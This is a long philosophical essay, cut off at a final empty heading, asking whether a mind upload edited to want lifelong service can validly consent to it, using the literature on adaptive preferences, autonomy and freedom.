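# Can an Uploaded Mind Consent to Bondage After Being Edited to Want It?

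## An upload edited until it agrees: the case and the questions

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from her brain into a computer, which nobody has yet done. In the usual picture, technicians would scan the brain closely enough to build a working model of it, and the model would then think, remember and decide much as the person did. Philosophers call such a model an upload or an emulation.

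An upload would be a person in the form of data, and whoever ran the computer could change the data. An owner who wanted a willing servant could edit an upload until it sincerely wished to serve him for life, and only then ask for its agreement, which it would sincerely give. Whether this agreement counts as consent is a question of moral philosophy, and most of the cases that help answer it are older than the computer: people who come to accept deprivation, slaves who report contentment, converts to cults, and patients whose treatment changes what they care about.

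### How to copy a mind, and how to change one

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts the proposed methods partly by what happens to the brain. In destructive uploading, which many expect to come first, technicians freeze the brain, record the positions and connections of its neurons layer by layer, and load the record into a program that simulates neurons. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time, model what each neuron does and take over its function. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record fine neural detail without harming the brain, and Chalmers did not expect one soon.

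He also lists delayed uploading, in which the scan happens now and someone switches the model on later. The delay shows that the stored mind is separate from the running one. A scan can sit on a disk for years, and someone can start it, stop it, or start it twice, creating two people who share every memory up to the moment of copying.

An upload must do more than sound like a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches the brain's behaviour by reproducing the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This matters for editing because, if an emulation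 reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour, whatever makes her care about her freedom has a counterpart somewhere in the model that an editor could try to change.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025), two philosophers who worry about the mistreatment of artificial minds, imagine developers who adjust an emulation's wiring and other settings by trial and error, and modify its goals to make it safe. In their account, the motive is that emulations would be easy to copy once made and would provide cheap labour. An editor might not need to know how a brain encodes its values. He could change some settings, run the result, see whether it agreed to work, and go back to the saved version if it refused.

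Uploads are very expensive to produce, which is one reason to expect an operator to keep a snapshot before editing one. A snapshot is a stored, unedited copy of the mind that someone can inspect or run. An operator with something to hide might delete it, but the edit doesn't require him to. Years of indoctrination, by contrast, leave no earlier copy of the person.

Uploading a human mind remains far off. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) presents a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google made with HHMI Janelia and other collaborators. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and no earlier brain map has as many neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but lacks, among other things, their exact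 strengths and delays. After hobbyists posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no method could record the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons and spikes. Stanford University has a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that researchers will train on scans of roughly 100 people, so it would not be a copy of any one person's brain. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Bradley and Saad allow that it may never come, and also that AI could speed up the research.

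### Nora

Nora is an adult of ordinary good sense. She agrees to a scan of her brain and wakes as an upload on a company's computers. The operator offers her a contract to serve an owner for life, with no enforceable right to leave. Service on those terms is bondage, even if the contract uses another word for it. Nora reads the contract and refuses.

The operator pauses her, saves a snapshot, edits her values without asking, and starts her again. Edited Nora remembers her whole life, including the refusal. She reads the same contract, understands every clause and signs. A year later she says she is happy, and nothing in her conduct suggests otherwise. When the operator tells her about the edit, she approves of it and says she used to make too much of independence. The operator still has the snapshot, and if someone started it, the woman who woke would refuse again.

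The details of the case are chosen to favour the operator. Nobody drugs edited Nora, lies to her or threatens her, since any of these would make the case easy to judge. This leaves only manufactured consent, which is agreement that a person gives because someone altered her so that she would give it.

The case also assumes that Nora is conscious. Chalmers argues that an upload could be. Suppose engineers replace a woman's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do exactly the same work, so that her behaviour never changes. If she lost consciousness, it would either vanish when they swapped one tiny part, which seems extremely unlikely, or fade gradually while she insisted that nothing was different, which would put her absurdly out of touch with her own experience. Chalmers thinks she would most likely stay conscious throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce the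 relevant parts of the brain, and people who hold that consciousness is essentially biological will reject the conclusion. For them, edited Nora is an unconscious machine, and the ethical problem mostly goes away.

Identity is harder to settle by assumption. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves a man called Dave alive alongside his upload. The living man seems to be Dave and the upload a copy, but then it is unclear why destroying the man's brain would make the copy Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it. Nora's case avoids the question of whether she survived uploading, because the original whose refusal matters is already an upload. But the edit raises a similar question. Edited Nora may be the same woman with new values, or a new woman with the old one's memories, and if someone starts the snapshot, there will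 be two candidates for being Nora.

### What the signature is supposed to do

Consent changes what other people may do to someone. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) borrows the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's line that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". The outward act can be the same with or without consent. If one person takes another's bicycle, whether he has wronged her depends on what she agreed to.

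Much therefore depends on whether Nora's signature counts as valid consent. Making someone work for life and barring her from leaving, without her consent, is among the worst things one person can do to another. If Nora's consent is valid, the operator looks more like an employer with an unusually long contract, unless nobody can consent to bondage.

The effect may also come in degrees. Enoch (2017) gives the example of boxing. Someone might think boxing so bad that a boxer's consent doesn't make it permissible to punch him, but still think the punch less wrong than if he had never agreed to fight. Edited Nora's signature could likewise make it less wrong to hold her without making it permissible.

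Consent normally has its full effect only if the person giving it meets three conditions. She must be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the matter. She must have the relevant information, since a false belief about what she is agreeing to can undo the agreement. And she must act voluntarily. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) gives an example in which Badguy credibly threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. Goodguy agrees and pays, but his agreement is worthless even though he understands the deal.

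Edited Nora seems to pass. The operator left her intelligence and memory alone, so she is as competent as before. She knows the terms, and when she later learns about the edit, she doesn't mind. An operator who didn't tell her about the edit before she signed could be accused of withholding something relevant, but he could avoid this by telling her first, and she would still sign. Her consent also seems voluntary, since nobody threatens her.

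Badguy's threat, however, makes one of Goodguy's options painful without changing his values. Goodguy still wants to keep his money and would say so if Badguy left the room. Nora's operator leaves her options as they were but changes what she wants, so she would not object even after he left, and a test designed to catch threats will miss the edit.

Widening the test to treat consent as involuntary whenever someone else caused the wish behind it would rule out far too much consent. Parents, teachers and friends cause many of a person's wishes, and as Enoch observes, presumably nobody's preferences are wholly self-made. We need to know what consent is for before we can say which outside causes invalidate it.

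### Sovereignty and nonalienation

Enoch answers that consent matters because autonomy does. An autonomous person is to a considerable extent the author of her own life, which makes her life better, other things being equal. She could hardly be its author if her consent or refusal made no difference to how others may treat her. He writes that if a creature's consent had little bearing on whether it was wrong to have sex with it, the creature would not be the author of that part of its life. Enoch admits that this explanation doesn't go very deep, because consent is itself close to morally basic. He also allows that consent may keep some of its importance when autonomy isn't at stake.

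"Autonomy" covers two values in his account. Sovereignty is having the last word on what concerns oneself, and nonalienation is having one's life determined by one's own deep commitments. They usually go together, because people who have the last word tend to use it in line with what they care about, but a person can have one without the other. If a government imposes a policy on a citizen without asking her, and the policy fits her principles exactly, her life stays in line with her commitments but she has lost the last word. Similarly, when a man has sworn off cigarettes and his wife hides a packet he bought in a weak moment, she overrules him but brings his life closer to his commitments.

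Enoch explains the power of consent mainly through nonalienation. Sovereignty is so close to that power that citing it nearly repeats the point, but he still mentions it as a reminder that nonalienation isn't the whole explanation.

Both values supported the original Nora's refusal, because she was exercising her final say and the refusal expressed what she cared about. The edit then overrode her sovereignty about as thoroughly as anything could, since it determined what she would value without anyone asking her.

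The signing is a less clear case. Edited Nora has the last word in that the operator waits for her answer, but if she had said no, he could have gone back to the snapshot and tried a different edit. Her last word means little if he can keep editing her until she gives the answer he wants. The contract also ends whatever sovereignty she has over her working life, because she can never take back her signature.

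Nonalienation seems better for the operator, because serving fits edited Nora's deepest values and living freely would now go against them. But it is unclear whether those values are hers in the sense that matters for autonomy. Enoch denies that their depth is enough. He holds that preferences shaped by injustice fall short of autonomy "even if endorsed", a view he develops for adaptive preferences, which people form because better alternatives are closed to them.

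Another of Enoch's ideas fits the case rather well, though he offers it about nudging, the practice of steering people's choices by how one presents them. In the abstract of a talk, he argues that a nudge need not violate sovereignty or nonalienation, but cuts the tie between them, so that the person no longer achieves nonalienation in virtue of being sovereign. Someone's life ordinarily matches her values because she had the say over it and used it, whereas the operator started with the life he wanted for Nora and edited her values to fit. One could grant that she has some sovereignty and some nonalienation and still think she lacks the connection between them, which is a large part of what makes either worth having.

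### Four questions

People who hear Nora's story tend to ask whether it is "all right", which can mean at least four different questions. Enoch separates several of them in his own discussion. Answering one often doesn't answer another.

Asking whether edited Nora's consent is valid means asking whether her signature entitles the owner to hold her to the contract. Answering no doesn't insult her. Enoch says of women who grow up under oppression that a choice can be less than autonomous because of a fault in the situation or in other people, while the chooser is still an agent in the fullest sense.

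Whether her life is good for her is a separate question from whether her consent is valid. Invalid consent can lead to a pleasant life, and people validly consent to marriages and jobs that make them miserable. She enjoys her life and it gives her what she wants, which on some theories of well-being is nearly all a good life requires. If, as Enoch holds, authorship of one's life is itself part of living well, then her life lacks something good, but that alone doesn't make it a bad life.

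The operator edited the original Nora before anyone signed anything, so even a signature that was valid for all the later years of service would come too late to authorise the edit. If edited Nora is the same person as the original, her approval might count as forgiveness. If she isn't, she is forgiving an injury to somebody else, and a worse one, because the edit ended the original's life, or at least suspended it for as long as the snapshot stays on the disk. All of this would be different if the original had asked for the edit.

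The other three answers don't determine what anyone should do now. In Enoch's view, a lack of autonomy removes one defence against interference but isn't itself a reason to interfere. Even if a court found the contract void and the original wronged, edited Nora would still be content and asking to go back to work. The court could delete her and start the snapshot, but that would do something to her, without her agreement, at least as drastic as what the operator did to the original. It could run both women. Or it could strike out the contract and leave her values alone. She would probably go back to work, but she would have a right to leave and would no longer be in bondage.

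## The fox and the woman who goes hungry: preferences fitted to poor options

Since the early 1980s, philosophers have debated what, if anything, is wrong with the preferences of people who come to want the little they can get. Nobody edits these people, yet their preferences fit their circumstances suspiciously well. Most of the tests one might apply to edited Nora come from this debate.

### The fox

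In the fable, a fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them and decides they must be sour. In *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fable to argue against utilitarianism, which he took to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By the fox's own account, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects never to eat them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster used the term "adaptive preference formation" for this process, in which people adjust their aspirations to their possibilities.

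Someone who sees that a wish is hopeless can also deliberately try to get rid of it, as the Stoics advised. Elster calls this character planning. According to Enoch, Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for changes that happen without the person's awareness, and thinks deliberate planning is more compatible with autonomy. The fox did not plan his change, and the preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes a blind drive that works "behind his back" and brings his desires into line with the world. Elster distinguishes both from manipulation, in which another person shapes the desires. Rulers often benefit when their subjects want very little, but the subjects may have lowered their hopes without the rulers' influence.

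Enoch tightens the definition with the example of a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent for composing and takes up philosophy. This doesn't show that her preferences have adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would turn down a career as a great composer if one miraculously opened up. A fox that gives up on the grapes because it learns that the climb is dangerous can also be mistaken for one with an adaptive preference, but it still likes grapes and has only learned the risk of getting them.

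On this definition, the operator's edit isn't adaptation. Nora lost interest in freedom because the operator altered her after she turned down a contract, not because freedom was out of reach. Nothing in her was responding to her prospects, even blindly. It would have been adaptation if the operator had left her values alone but kept her running on his machines for years, with no outside contact and no work except his, until she preferred serving to leaving. She would then resemble the fox. The edited Nora is instead a victim of manipulation, if manipulation includes methods that bypass her thinking altogether.

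*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) defends people who drop desires they can't fulfil, partly on Stoic grounds. Epictetus argued that whoever controls the things you want is your master, so you become freer by wanting only what depends on you. Nora's edit also fails to fit this defence, because it made her happiness depend on having an owner.

Adaptation and editing still raise a similar problem, and it is worse for uploads. According to the preface to Elster's book, if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so a theory based on satisfying preferences could not guide our choices. Human beings don't adapt that far. Breakey notes that people who are powerless in most parts of their lives tend to become helpless rather than come to like their powerlessness, and he takes this as a hint that everyone needs control over some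 part of life. If the operator can edit as well as Nora's story assumes, he can remove this limit on adaptation too. Her contentment is then poor evidence that she has what people need, because he could have produced it under almost any conditions.

### The woman who goes hungry

Enoch's main human example is a young woman in a very conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly eat too little so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She does the same and prefers it. The case comes from reports by the philosopher Serene Khader. Pettigrew (2024) retells it in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, specifying that the house has enough food for everyone and that the woman came to value her sacrifice because her society makes life hard for women who refuse it.

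Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used cases like this to argue against measuring justice by satisfied preferences. As Breakey describes their argument, women can adjust to conditions that nobody should have to accept, and under a theory that counts only preferences, that adjustment becomes a reason to leave the conditions alone. Sen and Nussbaum would instead judge a society by an objective list of "capabilities", the worthwhile things its members are able to do and be. Nussbaum concedes that this goes against what many women seem to want for themselves. She does not object to adaptation as such, since children who wished they could fly are better off for getting over it.

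Their argument applies to edited Nora with little change. She would count as a success in a survey of satisfied preferences, which seems a good reason not to rely on the survey. Whether her consent is valid is a separate question.

H. E. Baber replied in 2007 that many of the women in these examples have no strange preferences to explain, because they choose the best option open to them and would take a better one if they could. Nussbaum's own example of Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage, fits this reply rather well. Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad, but thought it "just something women have to put up with". Breakey points out that she hates the abuse and has resigned herself to it, but hasn't come to prefer it.

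Enoch makes much the same point about a Mormon woman who agrees to become a man's third wife. If she only prefers this to staying single in her community, she may be choosing sensibly, and a state that forbade the marriage without improving her other options would wrong her further. But she has consented only to marrying rather than staying single, not to having just those two choices.

An upload who signs because her operator will otherwise delete her is like the women Baber describes. She is making the best of a terrible choice, and her signature doesn't excuse whoever arranged it. Edited Nora, however, would turn down a free life with money and friends if someone offered it. She is closer to the hungry woman as Enoch describes her, who would go on eating too little even if nobody expected it of her. If anything is wrong with preferences like these, it must be something other than a lack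 of better options.

### Four places to look for a defect

Irrationality is an obvious candidate. Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect, and he uses a distinction from Derek Parfit to explain how. If someone pays you to want a saucer of mud, the money gives you a reason to want the mud but doesn't make the mud more desirable. Similarly, the teenager who talks herself into preferring philosophy does so because her old preference has become painful, without learning anything new about philosophy or music. But Enoch denies that this makes her less autonomous, and he seems right. She may have excellent reasons to stop wanting what she can't have. It also doesn't matter that the process was partly unconscious, since most of what people want is shaped partly by causes they don't know about.

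Edited Nora isn't guilty of even this much irrationality, because she wasn't responding to any reasons when the operator changed her. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues instead that the mistake in some adaptive preferences is a change in the meaning of the reasons behind them. Nora might be making that mistake if she called her bondage "independence", but in the story she uses the word correctly and thinks independence is overrated. A careful editor can avoid producing irrational servants, so the wrong must be something other than irrationality.

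Ben Colburn proposed in 2011 that the trouble is covert influence, meaning that some preferences have an explanation that must stay hidden from the person who holds them. The fox fits this well, since he could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour once he saw that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Bruckner replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn hadn't shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. He objected partly that a "reason" for a preference can mean either its cause or its justification. Someone might discover what caused her liking for ice cream and still like it. What sustains a preference may also differ from what started it. Bruckner added that Colburn seemed sympathetic to a repudiation condition, which says roughly that a hidden cause undermines a preference only if the person would disown the preference after learning its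 cause.

Nora's operator doesn't need to hide the edit, because she would sign even if he told her about it first. Nothing would then be covert, and she wouldn't repudiate anything. If he does keep the edit secret, that is a further wrong, but it can't be the main one.

Nora also easily meets Bruckner's own standard. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. In Breakey's account of the test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, and it matters whether she could autonomously keep it, not how she acquired it. Bruckner later said that the reflection should cover the process that formed the preference as well as its content. Nora, once informed, endorses both, but she reflects using values the operator has adjusted. Enoch makes the same objection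 to any theory that requires only harmony within a person, such as Harry Frankfurt's test of whether she wants to have the desires she acts on. The hungry woman may fully endorse her hunger, and that seems to make her less autonomous.

A third suggestion is that the fault lies in what these people want. Going hungry so that others can overeat is bad for the woman and unfair to her, and one might say that nobody could autonomously want it. Enoch disagrees, and imagines a woman who eats less for her husband's sake, purely out of love, in a society where nobody expects it. She may be unwise, but the choice looks like her own. Pettigrew makes a similar point with the Angel in the House, Virginia Woolf's portrait of a woman so unselfish that she takes the leg of the chicken and sits in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society reasoned his way to the same selflessness, we might find him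 odd and even admirable, but we wouldn't doubt his autonomy.

A test that judges preferences by their content would probably count against Nora's, since bondage seems a bad thing to want if anything is. But it would count equally against the preference of an unedited upload who wanted lifelong service after thinking about it for years. It would also miss the wrong done when an operator edits a cruel upload into a kind one against its will. Enoch argues that preferences improved by unjust means still lack autonomy, even though their content is fine. The kind upload and edited Nora seem to have suffered the same sort of wrong, which has little to do with what they want.

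Khader also asks what would happen if conditions improved. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she considers a preference suspect, roughly, if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person might well give it up under better conditions and with a chance to examine it. In practice, someone could help the hungry woman get an income and spend time with women who eat properly, then see whether she still went hungry.

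Khader's test works badly for edits. The operator can fix Nora's wish to serve so firmly that no improvement in her circumstances would change it, and the more thorough he is, the less suspect her preference will look. This is hardly a criticism of Khader, who was writing about human beings, and better conditions do tend to change them. One could amend the test by asking whether Nora would change her mind if she got her old values back. She would, but so would anyone whose underlying values were replaced. Her change of mind is therefore no evidence against the edited preference unless we already have some reason to treat her old values as the ones that count.

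Rosa Terlazzo's 2016 account points towards such a reason. She calls it "indirectly substantive" because it applies moral standards to the process that shapes a preference rather than to the preference's content. As Enoch describes it, she emphasises how good the person's options were while the preference was forming. The hungry woman's options were poor. Nora's are harder to describe, since she nominally had a good option, to refuse, and she took it. Refusing doesn't seem to be much of an option if the operator responds by rewriting her, but that is an objection to what he did rather than to the choices he offered.

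### Injustice as a cause

Enoch says he is following Terlazzo in holding that a preference is nonautonomous if injustice to the person who holds it shaped it "in the appropriate way". By injustice he means conditions that violate her rights or entitlements. He doesn't offer this as a definition of autonomy, and he allows that a preference can also be nonautonomous because it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's deeper desires.

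He illustrates the criterion by changing the fable. In the original, the fox has suffered no injustice, so his dislike of grapes may be silly but isn't nonautonomous in this sense. In the changed version, the fox had a right to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then stopped wanting grapes, his new preference would be nonautonomous.

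The difference affects consent. If the teenager who has turned to philosophy gives you her musical instruments, you aren't a thief, even if her new preference is a clear case of adaptation. If somebody drove her out of music by lying about her prospects, her gift may lack the full force of consent, and Enoch thinks this is so even if someone else told the lie. The same would apply to an owner who buys Nora's contract from the operator in good faith. His ignorance may affect how we should judge him, but it can't improve her consent.

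Enoch admits that the criterion relies on some account of what people are owed, but adds that we can usually work from clear cases of injustice. If an operator tries to avoid the criterion by denying that uploads have rights, then by his own account he never needed Nora's consent, and it is hard to see why he bothered to get it.

The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some preferences that injustice helped cause. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and kept for years in a room with little besides a piano. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but he doesn't think it makes the preference any less his. He suggests this is because the piano has little to do with the confinement being unjust. To count, the shaping has to be sensitive to the injustice as an injustice. He admits that he can't spell this out fully, and says only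 that "often we know a deviant causal chain when we see it".

This could be a problem for applying the criterion to Nora, because the same edit would have produced the same wish if she had asked for it. In that sense, her wish doesn't depend on the injustice. But the better comparison is with what would have happened if the operator had respected her rights. He would have accepted her refusal, and she would have gone on refusing. He edited her to get round that refusal, whereas the kidnapper, as far as we know, had no interest in music. So the wrong and her preference seem about as directly connected as they could be.

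Breakey has a harder example than the piano. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her tennis and coerced her into relentless practice throughout her childhood. She is now an adult, free of them, and she loves the game. Her parents coerced her into the same activity she came to love, so Enoch may have to say that her preference began with an autonomy deficit. Breakey thinks we should probably respect it anyway, since stopping her from playing would do her real harm. Someone might say this about edited Nora too, and it is a fair argument against dragging her away from her work, but it doesn't support the contract. Amy is still free to give up tennis, and respect for what she likes now is no reason to bar her from ever stopping.

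On Enoch's account, autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it, and the larger the part that injustice played compared with other causes. An unjust society probably played a large part in the hungry woman's preference, but affection for her family may have played some part too. Enoch also allows that a preference caused by injustice may be autonomous if something else would have been enough to cause it anyway. Nora's operator can't claim this about her wish to serve, because he knows what she chose when he left her alone. The edit accounts for nearly all of that wish, and rewriting an adult's values against her will is a very serious injustice, so by both measures her wish is about as far from autonomous as a preference can be.

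This explanation could become circular. If injustice is what makes Nora's preference nonautonomous, that injustice can't consist in giving her a nonautonomous preference. Enoch avoids the problem with a rule that an earlier violation of a person's autonomy can count as the injustice that makes a later preference nonautonomous. Before Nora had the new wish, the operator overrode a decision that was hers to make, so her case includes such a violation.

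### The activist and the well-designed society

Pettigrew accepts that history matters but doubts that Enoch has found the right feature of it. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prefers to deal with his problems alone. The man can't stop street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and eventually he would choose to fight alongside his friends even if he could win alone. The homophobia produced this preference by closing off the alternative, so it is nonautonomous by Enoch's criterion. Pettigrew hesitates to call it that, and most readers probably will too.

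He also gives the example of a society where people believe boys are innately wise and never correct them, but criticise girls whenever they are selfish or cruel. This treatment insults the girls, but they grow up with much sounder values than the boys, and it would be strange to say those values are not fully their own.

Enoch could try to treat the activist like the pianist, but the injustice isn't incidental to what the activist came to value. He does better to argue, as he does elsewhere in his account, that people can make a nonautonomous preference their own by endorsing it later. Pettigrew has since offered a different kind of explanation in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He now thinks that when unjust social pressure forms a preference, the effect on consent depends on exactly how the pressure works and how much room it leaves for the person's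 own agency.

Pettigrew's example is Holt, who never wanted children but gives in to pressure from society and a partner. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull and repetitive as part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because the preference came from paying close attention to the thing itself. He contrasts Holt with a woman who gives away an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself, and so she learned to want nothing. Taking the ornament would be wrong, though less wrong than if she had never offered it. Threats leave a person little room to decide what to value. A one-sided upbringing may leave that room but provide few resources for deciding, such as other ways of thinking. Involuntary hypnosis, he says, would thwart a person's agency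 entirely.

The operator's edit is much like involuntary hypnosis. Nora didn't come to want service by examining it more closely, and she never had a chance to conclude that she still disliked it. So although Pettigrew and Enoch disagree about the activist, they should agree about Nora.

Enoch and Pettigrew might well disagree about the slower operator, who forces an unedited Nora to work for him until she comes to like it. On Enoch's criterion, her liking is nonautonomous unless she somehow makes it her own. For Pettigrew, it depends on how the liking came about. If she adjusted because resentment was dangerous, she is like the person with the ornament. If she found something in the work that she had overlooked, she is more like Holt, and her consent to further service might count. That result is uncomfortable, since she was a captive when she found it. Pettigrew can soften it, because he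 finds Holt's mechanism acceptable on the grounds that it leaves people to make up their own minds. A captor who controls everything Nora sees, and who means to keep her whatever she decides, hasn't really left her to do that.

Pettigrew's other objection, from 2024, is that Enoch's criterion may be circular. Part of what makes a society oppressive, he suggests, is that its members don't get what they want, or get only things they want because of bad adaptation. But on Enoch's account, whether their adaptation is bad depends on whether the society is oppressive. A society could be designed to produce exactly the preferences it then satisfies. The roles open to women would involve caring for others, the roles open to men would reward looking after oneself, and everyone would grow up mildly inclined towards the role on offer. Nobody's preferences would be extreme, and all of them would be satisfied.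 Pettigrew thinks there may be no fact about whether this society is oppressive, rather than a fact that is hard to discover, because whether it is oppressive depends on whether the adaptation is bad, and vice versa.

One can resist the opening step by holding that oppression consists in violating people's rights, which a society can do however satisfied its members are. This helps Enoch somewhat, but he then has to say which rights the women in the designed society have lost, and that isn't obvious.

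Nora's contract looks like the designed society on a small scale, since the operator creates the wish to serve and then satisfies it. Her case avoids the circularity because she had a life before the edit. We can say that the operator wronged her by overriding her earlier refusal without first judging her new wish, and the snapshot is a record of the woman who refused. The women in Pettigrew's society grew up in their roles and have no earlier adult values to override, so a critic of that society has to begin with some account of what it owed them as children.

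### If Nora knows about the edit

So far, telling Nora about the edit has only helped the operator. He can no longer be accused of secrecy, and she can pass a test of reflective endorsement. It might also help him meet Enoch's criterion, which allows for a person to make a preference her own. Enoch suggests that this may require her to understand what was wrong with how the preference arose and then knowingly endorse it. He adds in a note that serious reflection may be necessary, and that the motives behind the endorsement should not themselves suffer from an autonomy deficit.

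Edited Nora meets the condition about understanding. She knows that the operator overrode her refusal, and she could probably explain Enoch's theory. But she fails the condition about motives. She approves of the edit because she no longer cares much about independence, and the edit caused that change. Her approval has the same unjust source as the preference it is supposed to validate, however often she repeats it.

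Suppose instead that the operator makes a narrower edit, giving Nora a strong liking for service and changing nothing else. She notices the new liking, learns where it came from, and judges it by standards the edit left unchanged. After long thought, she may decide that it has made her life better and that she wants to keep it. Her case could then meet Enoch's conditions, and the liking could become hers much as tennis became Amy's, although the operator would still have wronged her by installing it.

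But the standards the operator left alone are the ones that led Nora to refuse before the edit. If she enjoys serving and still cares about her independence, she can easily satisfy both by taking the job and striking out the clause that stops her from leaving. Her new liking might be strong enough to make her sign anyway, but the operator can't count on it. To be sure she signs, he has to edit her standards too, and then her approval can no longer make the preference her own.

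## The contented slave: whether endorsement makes bondage acceptable

Philosophers discussed willing bondage long before anyone imagined an upload. In the usual example, a slave sincerely says he is content and would turn down an offer of freedom. Most people think his slavery is still wrong, so they count it against a theory if it implies that nothing is wrong with his situation.

Writers have used this happy-slave objection against three ideas: that being free means being able to do what you want, that a life is autonomous if the person sincerely endorses it, and that people are well off when they get what they prefer. None of these ideas is directly about consent. An owner could admit that edited Nora is unfree, lacks autonomy and is badly off, and still point out that she agreed to her bondage.

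### The tyrant who liberates his subjects

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin attacked a definition he found in John Stuart Mill, that liberty is the ability to do what one wishes. If that is right, someone who can do little of what she wishes can free herself by wishing for less. A tyrant can also free his subjects this way, by conditioning them until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. They can then do everything they wish, so by the definition he has liberated them. Berlin thinks the tyrant has only made them feel free, and that the definition must therefore be wrong.

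A Stoic such as Epictetus could respond by accepting the conclusion. Berlin allows that self-denial can bring serenity and strength, but compares it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. Nora may well be in the state of mind the Stoic describes, but that does not show that she can leave her owner.

Repairing the definition is easier. In a later introduction to the lecture, Berlin measured freedom by how many doors are open to a person, including doors she doesn't want to go through. By that measure, Nora's contract makes her much less free because it prevents her from leaving, even though she doesn't want to.

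The edit itself, though, changed Nora's wishes and left her options as they were. Berlin's argument therefore implies that bondage leaves her unfree, but it doesn't settle whether she validly agreed to it. His separate, Kantian objection to the edit is that anyone who shapes people against their will to his own pattern treats them "as objects without wills of their own".

### The kind master

Suppose Nora's owner is kind and lets her spend her days much as she likes. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master dominates her, meaning that he can interfere in her choices at will without having to consider her interests. Even if he never interferes, she does as she likes only because he lets her, and he could change his mind at any time.

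Pettit later argued, in a 2011 article on Berlin, that anyone who accepts the tyrant example should also accept that you can't free yourself by winning over the person who controls your options. That would no more make you free than adjusting your wishes to the options you happen to have. Freedom requires options that nobody can take away at will.

Some critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that someone's power over you reduces your freedom only to the extent that they might use it. If so, a reliably kind owner reduces Nora's freedom only slightly. This may be right about a single day, but it is less convincing about a lifetime, in which the owner may go bankrupt, die, or sell the contract to somebody worse without Nora having any say.

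Pettit also denies that agreeing to someone's power makes it harmless. A person who freely contracts into slavery has a master just as a captive does. This is the first argument so far that still holds when the owner replies that Nora agreed.

### Whether a slave can be autonomous

Many theories of autonomy are content-neutral, meaning that they put no limit on what an autonomous person may want. If she reflects properly on her values and accepts them, she is autonomous, even if they lead her to serve a master. Mary Walsh points out in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* that on such theories people can autonomously choose not to be autonomous.

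Critics use the happy slave to argue that reflecting on one's life and endorsing it can't be enough to make it autonomous. They argue that someone could reflect properly and still endorse being a slave, yet no slave leads an autonomous life.

A defender could once have doubted that anybody would endorse slavery after thinking it through. That reply is harder to make now that Nora's operator can produce someone who does. Most of the disagreement is over the second premise.

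According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power over the choices that matter to the direction of her life, and that no state of mind can replace that power. A medieval serf lacked it because his lord controlled the routine business of his life. Oshana's best-known example is a woman living under the Taliban. She is not allowed to support herself, has no legal custody of her children, can travel only with permission and a male relative, and expects swift punishment for any show of independence. Even if she endorses all this, Oshana says, she can pursue her plans only as long as someone else allows it. By contrast, a newly released prisoner can be autonomous even if he would prefer to go back to prison.

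Oshana's argument doesn't depend on the edit. She should say the same about edited Nora as about an upload who had longed to serve since childhood, because neither controls her life once she has signed.

Oshana's theory also concerns how a person lives over time, which leaves room for autonomy in particular choices. A free woman might autonomously choose to become a slave, and Oshana could accept this while denying that the woman was autonomous afterwards. Edited Nora wasn't free when she signed, since the operator already controlled the computer she ran on. But a more patient operator could edit her, release her with money and legal rights, and wait for her to come back and ask for the contract. On Oshana's theory, Nora would not be autonomous once bound, but that alone would not make her signature invalid.

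### The case for calling her autonomous

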